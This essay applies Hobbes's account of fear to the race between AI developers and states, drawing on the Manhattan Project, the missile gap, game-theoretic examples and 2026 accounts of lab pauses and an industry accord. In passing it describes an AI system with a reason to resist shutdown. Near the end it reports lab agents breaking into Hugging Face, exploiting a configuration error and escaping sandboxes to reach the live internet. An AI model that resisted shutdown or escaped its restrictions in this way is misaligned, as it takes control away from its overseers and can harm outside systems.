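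This is good evidence against a secret Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a race of any kind. The American government has not centralised its computing power either, and one of Trump's advisers, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. American companies are clearly racing, but someone who looked only at government policy might conclude that the United States was not. Chinese companies have stayed fairly close behind the American ones.

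In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Critics complained that the commission offered little evidence of a competing Chinese project. For most of its existence, the original Manhattan Project had no serious German rival, though its scientists did not know this.

### The German bomb

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years earlier, realized that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. Their fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists and Hitler was about to invade Poland.

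Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and annual spending on it later peaked at 0.4% of American national income. The Americans kept racing Germany to build a bomb after June 1942, when the German leadership decided against a similar effort. German experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg had also been unable to guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

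In November 1944, Allied investigators captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg and found proof that Germany had no atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project because he thought an Allied bomb was the only way to deter Hitler from using a German one. He resigned when he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its attempt. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

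Rotblat wrote in 1985 that many of his colleagues had stayed on the bomb project because they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared that leaving would damage their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested a bomb in July, and in August they dropped two on Japan. Before the bombs were dropped, Szilard had organised a petition, signed by about 70 scientists, against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

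By Hobbes's standard, fear of Germany excused the scientists from 1939 for as long as they sincerely believed in the threat of a German bomb. It could not excuse anyone who had heard the news from Strasbourg that Germany didn't have one. But by then the project had many thousands of staff, a nearly finished weapon and a war with Japan in which to use it, so hardly anyone needed fear of Germany as a reason to continue. If American AI companies learned tomorrow that China was not racing, they would also have other reasons to continue, including competition with one another.

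### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A panel advising President Eisenhower warned in November that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA were predicting that the Soviet Union would have several hundred of these missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. That many missiles might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

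Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, worked 70-hour weeks on the problem. He later recalled that he and a colleague, both in their late twenties, had not joined RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

In 1961 the Americans used satellite photographs to produce a new estimate of Soviet missiles. As Ellsberg remembered it, the Soviet Union had four operational missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones, so the missile gap was in America's favour. Ellsberg concluded that he had misjudged Soviet aims as well as Soviet numbers, because a government seeking world conquest would have built far more missiles while it had the chance.

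Several people found the false belief in a missile gap useful. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages because he wanted Americans to be afraid of him. The US Air Force wanted more missiles of its own. John F. Kennedy used the gap to attack President Eisenhower's party in the 1960 election. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he did not want to publish the secret intelligence that might have settled the argument.

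Correcting the belief did not undo its effects. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The truth also frightened the Soviet leadership. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead, which ended Khrushchev's bluff and publicly exposed him as the weaker party. This probably contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

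A gap in AI would be harder to disprove than the missile gap was. Satellites can photograph missile sites, and missiles of the same type are about equally dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but the picture does not show whether the researchers inside have found a better algorithm. Disproving the missile gap took about four years, and AI could change enormously in that time.

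### How the belief can come true

The Soviet Union was not racing in 1958 the way Ellsberg and his colleagues believed, but by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of this was a response to the American build-up, though some of it surely was. An American who had warned of a missile race in 1958 could then have said he had been right all along.

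Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the danger of an AI race from the danger of talking about one. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes rivals suspicious of each other and makes cooperation look naive. An essay collection from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge makes a similar case. According to the summary in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the race framing is powerful because it can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate. Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as calling the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly for this reason.

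Beliefs about the stakes can go wrong when each side treats the other's spending as evidence about them. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that losing the AI race would be fatal. It also thinks a rival would be three times as likely to spend heavily if this were true as if it were false. When the rival does spend heavily, the government should raise its estimate to about 43%. It then increases its own spending, and the rival does the same. If the government counts this as new evidence of equal strength, its estimate rises to 69%, and another round takes it to 87%. But if the rival was only responding to the government's spending, the last two rounds contained no information about the stakes. Companies can make the same mistake when they point to one another's budgets as proof that they can't risk spending less.

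Hostile measures can have a similar effect. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls on technology lead China to retaliate. As the controls tighten, the report expects a cornered China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Americans would then have better evidence that China was dangerous than they had when the controls began. Hostile rhetoric can also weaken the people in China who might have slowed the race. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

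A company that fears second place would ruin it can make that fear come true by borrowing. Suppose a developer has no debt and would earn $10 billion a year in first place or $4 billion in second. It would survive in either position, but its founder is convinced that second place is fatal, so he borrows $50 billion at 10% interest to make sure of coming first. The company now owes $5 billion a year in interest, so it would lose $1 billion a year in second place. The loan has made second place as dangerous as he wrongly believed it was. If his rival borrows as much for the same reason, neither company improves its chances of coming first, and the one that comes second will probably be ruined.

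The belief that the winner will take everything can start a race, make rivals hostile and leave the loser with debts it cannot pay, but it cannot make superintelligence possible or ensure that whoever builds it will be able to disarm everyone else. A rival's enormous budget is therefore good evidence that there is a race, but very little evidence that the winner will take everything.

### The cost of worrying too little

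A government might reply that it would rather be embarrassed by a false alarm than defeated by a threat it had ignored. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade or more to build an atomic bomb, but it needed only four years. Governments have also made both mistakes at the same time. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating. After signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, so anyone who trusted its signature underestimated the threat.

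There are also reasons to think the fear of losing could be correct this time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers the claim that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning the end of Communist Party rule or of China's position as a great power. A small lead could have this effect if automated research turned it into a large one, but IAPS notes that coming second by a week would not by itself disempower China.

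Whether it makes sense to act on an uncertain fear depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is racing towards a decisive advantage. Ignoring a real threat would do a government 100 units of harm. Responding would prevent that harm but do 5 units of its own, whether or not the threat was real. Ignoring the danger has an expected harm of 10 units, so the government should respond, even though the threat is probably not real. But if responding would provoke the rival and so do 15 units of harm, the government should hold back. People who want to race often assume that a false alarm would do little harm. Katzke and Futerman assume it would do a great deal, because they think a race would make war and the loss of control over AI more likely.

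Finding out whether the threat is real may be better still. If the government could learn this for certain at a cost of 1, and then respond only when necessary, its expected cost would be 1.5 with the cheap response and 2.5 with the expensive one. In practice, intelligence is never certain, and on AI it may be poor. But these figures suggest that a government afraid of losing should spend heavily on learning what its rivals are doing and welcome inspections that would reveal it.

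A government that has to act before it knows what a rival will do can still decide in advance what evidence would make it stop. Szilard was right to raise the alarm about a German atomic bomb in 1939, when nobody could have known that Germany would give up trying to build one. The Manhattan Project's leaders had no plan for what to do if Germany gave up, and they kept building their own bomb after they learned that it had.

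## Whether a shared catastrophe gives rivals a reason for peace

Peace can protect everyone in Hobbes's natural condition from violent death, but no agreement can put every AI developer first. Developers who fear falling behind could still agree to slow down together and keep their current order.

### Slowing down in the same order

Suppose two developers each value first place at 1 and second place at 0.4, and the current leader has a 60% chance of winning if they race. Racing is then worth 0.76 to the leader and 0.64 to the follower. If they slow down equally, so that the leader is sure to finish first, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 0.4, which is a gain of 0.24 for the leader and a loss of the same amount for the follower.

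An equal slowdown therefore suits a developer that wants to keep its position, but not one that hopes to improve it. The leader also can't profit by compensating the follower for its consent, because it would have to hand over everything it had gained.

A shared catastrophe changes this. Suppose the race has a probability *p* of killing everyone, an outcome worth 0 to both developers, and that slowing down removes the danger. Racing is then worth 0.64(1 − *p*) to the follower, so it accepts second place if *p* is at least 37.5%. If it values the catastrophe at −1 instead of 0, a *p* of about 15% is enough, and at −10, about 2%. As in Roussel's model, the choice depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing.

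Even when the danger is smaller, both sides can gain from a bargain. If *p* is 10% and the catastrophe is worth 0, the leader gains about 0.32 by slowing down and the follower loses about 0.18. The leader could give the follower 0.2 from its winnings, and both would be better off than if they had raced.

Rivals would still have to agree on what counts as slowing down. Suppose the leader's model scores 100, the follower's scores 90, and each normally improves by 10 points a month. If both move at half speed, the scores after two months are 110 and 100, and the follower has taken twice as long to reach the leader's old position. If they agree instead that nobody may go above 100 for two months, the follower catches up after one. A ceiling therefore eliminates the lead that a speed limit would preserve. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as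 moderating how soon developers reach a specified level of capability, which is closer to a ceiling.

Hobbes's second law of nature tells each man to keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. This bargain is fair between people who are equally easy to kill, but equal limits on speed make a leader's existing advantage over a follower more secure. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Whatever the newspaper's motives, a country in second place has reason to make this complaint.

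The United States might stay ahead even if it slowed down without China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind. They train on the answers of American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice as far as they are now. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. Lifland and colleagues also expect an American slowdown to slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have worse models and algorithms to steal.

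If these estimates are right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, so fear of China is a weaker reason for haste than it looks. But delaying releases does not slow research, and a company could meet the rule and still have a dangerous model in its own data centre.

### A death that nobody intends

Hobbes thought people were roughly equal because even the weakest could kill the strongest. The possibility of a catastrophe that kills everyone would restore that equality among AI developers, since one that is months behind the leader may still be able to build a system that kills both companies' staff. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

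A developer therefore gains little protection by being careful alone. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, its staff still face a risk of about 19% from the other four. Like a man in the state of nature, that developer needs the others to change their behaviour too.

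In Hobbes, the danger comes from other people, so someone who kills or subdues his neighbours becomes safer, at least for a time. An AI catastrophe could come from any developer's system, including that of the developer who wins the race. Being first therefore protects a developer from this danger only if its system is safer than the one its rival would have built.

The danger is also harder to foresee than violent death. Everyone in Hobbes's natural condition knows what violent death is, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Hobbes meant foresight when he wrote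 about fear, so a competitor who does not foresee the catastrophe has no motive to avoid it. In the earlier example with a catastrophe worth −1, a follower who puts the risk at 20% will stop, and one who puts it at 5% will race.

Distrust could also arise between people and the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues describe people who fear losing control to an AI system, while the system has a reason to stop them from shutting it down. Each side might then do better by striking first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. The threat from the AI could unite human rivals, much as Hobbes's weak men defeat a strong one by joining others "in the same danger".

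Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to describe how people who favour racing see the choice between two states. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose each state that races creates a danger that lowers both states' payoffs by *x*. If the other state holds back, a state gets 4 − *x* by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other races, it gets 2 − 2*x* by racing and −*x* by holding back. When *x* is between 1 and 2, each state does better by copying the other. Hobbes's second law fits this case because it requires each party to hold back only if the others do too.

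### "Better us than them"

A developer that fears the catastrophe may still race because it believes somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that the builder should be careful. Anthropic has used a version of this argument against pausing while others continue. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes its warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also says that democracies must lead authoritarian states in AI. Aschenbrenner made a similar case for the United States, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe.

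Suppose a careful developer's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and its rival's has a 20% chance. If the careful developer wins the race and can stop the rival from finishing, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If it can't stop the rival, the world faces both systems and a 28% risk, which is worse than if the careful developer had stayed out.

Racing may also make the rival hurry. Suppose this raises the rival's risk to 30%, and the careful developer has a 60% chance of winning and then stopping the rival. The overall risk is 18%, just below the original 20%. If the careful developer also has to cut corners, raising its own risk to 15%, the overall risk is 21%.

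So the argument for racing works only if the rival would go ahead anyway, one's own system would be safer even after a hurried race, and the winner could prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. A winner able to do that would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, and according to the Manhattan Trap argument, its rivals would have strong reasons to prevent this. A developer with a lead of only a few weeks also has little time to spend on safety. Rendall and colleagues add that although Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would care about a safety regime, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

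Several developers can sincerely believe that they are the careful ones. Hobbes says that people overrate their own wisdom because "they see their own wit at hand, and other men's at a distance". A lab's staff likewise know their own precautions in more detail than their rivals'. An inspector with access to several labs would be a better judge of which labs are careful.

One test of the argument's sincerity is whether the speaker would still object if the rival's system were the safer one. Many Americans would object if the rival were the Chinese government, because they fear an authoritarian state that controls a perfectly obedient AI. They may be right, but then they are weighing the risk of conquest against the risk of extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials who faced a choice to "risk omnicide or lose" might take the risk. They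 cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as a precedent.

### Whose fear decides

A company is not alive, but a catastrophe would kill its managers, engineers and shareholders. In Hobbes's state of nature, each person who may die decides how to respond to the danger, but few of the people AI might kill have any say in how fast the labs develop it.

In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research done by AI could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Without promising to stop work, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together.

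Continuing to build frontier AI can be reasonable even for someone who fears for his life. An engineer who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing him barely changes that risk by resigning, and his replacement may be less worried. An executive has more influence, but if pausing his company would lower the risk only from 10% to 9%, his chance of survival rises by one percentage point and he may lose the company. If a rule binding every company would lower the risk to 2%, his chance of survival rises by eight points and he keeps his position. His fear can therefore lead him to want a common rule even if it is too weak to make him pause alone.

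Almost none of the people who would die in a shared catastrophe work at an AI lab. The rest cannot slow a lab by resigning, so they depend on governments, whose leaders may fear losing an election or a war more than they fear an AI system that does not yet exist.

### What moved the developers in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. A month later, Anthropic changed what it would do if it could not move both that fast and that carefully.

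Anthropic promised in its original safety policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February it dropped this promise, and it no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

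The new policy makes Anthropic's caution depend on its place in the race. Fear of catastrophe could also have produced this policy, if Anthropic was right that dropping out would leave less careful companies in charge. Hobbes would not have blamed it for refusing to disarm alone. Anthropic's behavior with a long lead would be stronger evidence of which fear drives it, because it could no longer say that a pause would let someone worse go first.

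OpenAI did slow down alone. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical cyberattack abilities. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman's view that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

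OpenAI paused at a difficult time for its business, which suggests that fear of falling behind was not its only motive. *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that some investors were disappointed with the company's growth. OpenAI had second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, while Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion. Liu also reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the pause with Meta's acceleration.

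OpenAI may have paused for reasons other than fear of human extinction. Its own agents had attacked another company, and a second attack could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and regulation. Liu mentions people online who suspected the pause was a marketing exercise or an excuse for disappointing training runs, and outsiders cannot easily rule out either. The pause also carried little competitive risk, because Altman still expected to release new models soon, and two weeks is less than a third of the seven weeks that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

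OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of agents escaping, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October.

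Both pauses followed incidents with OpenAI's own systems. A company worried about liability would pause then, since it would have to pay for damage its own agents did. So would a company worried about losing control of AI, since its own models are the ones it can stop. A long pause prompted by danger at a rival would be better evidence of worry about losing control.

Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he said the incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors had changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet, and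 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Those are reasons to fear a catastrophe, but the terms of Amodei's plan also protect against falling behind. Anthropic's only immediate commitment was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which need not slow it down. The limits on speed require other companies in democracies to join, and later other governments. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it cannot overtake.

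Money may also have mattered. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed confidential draft papers for a possible sale of shares to the public. Its proposal to limit its own growth might reassure investors by making it look responsible, or it might alarm them. Musk endorsed the plan, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed.

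The fear of catastrophe best explains why these executives began to talk about slowing down, since they had feared falling behind for years without doing so. The fear of falling behind best explains why they attached conditions, although Hobbes's frightened men attach conditions too. The developers' conduct is therefore consistent with a real fear of death, but until someone offers them an enforceable agreement, it is also consistent with being willing to talk about peace while they race.

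### Auditors, but no speed limit

By December 2026 nobody had offered rival AI developers a reason for peace. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman presented three pacing proposals, already discussed in the industry, to OpenAI's employees, and predicts that it will be hard to get every frontier developer to agree. Amodei had warned that, because of legal obstacles, companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination. Those obstacles probably include the antitrust risk that Felstead describes.

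The American government was working on a different agreement. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set, all of which a company could meet without slowing its AI development. By the end of December, each company was to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for controls to keep the models out of systems they should not enter. By the end of January 2027, it was to have minimum standards for those controls and aim for a meeting of independent directors to review its compliance.

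Auditors could still help prepare for a slowdown, because no developer will slow down unless it can find out whether the others have too. But the companies had not agreed to let auditors check how fast each was moving, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. Hobbes thought that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word" unless he fears the consequences. A company that ignored the accord would risk bad publicity and the president's anger, but it might gain a few weeks in the race.
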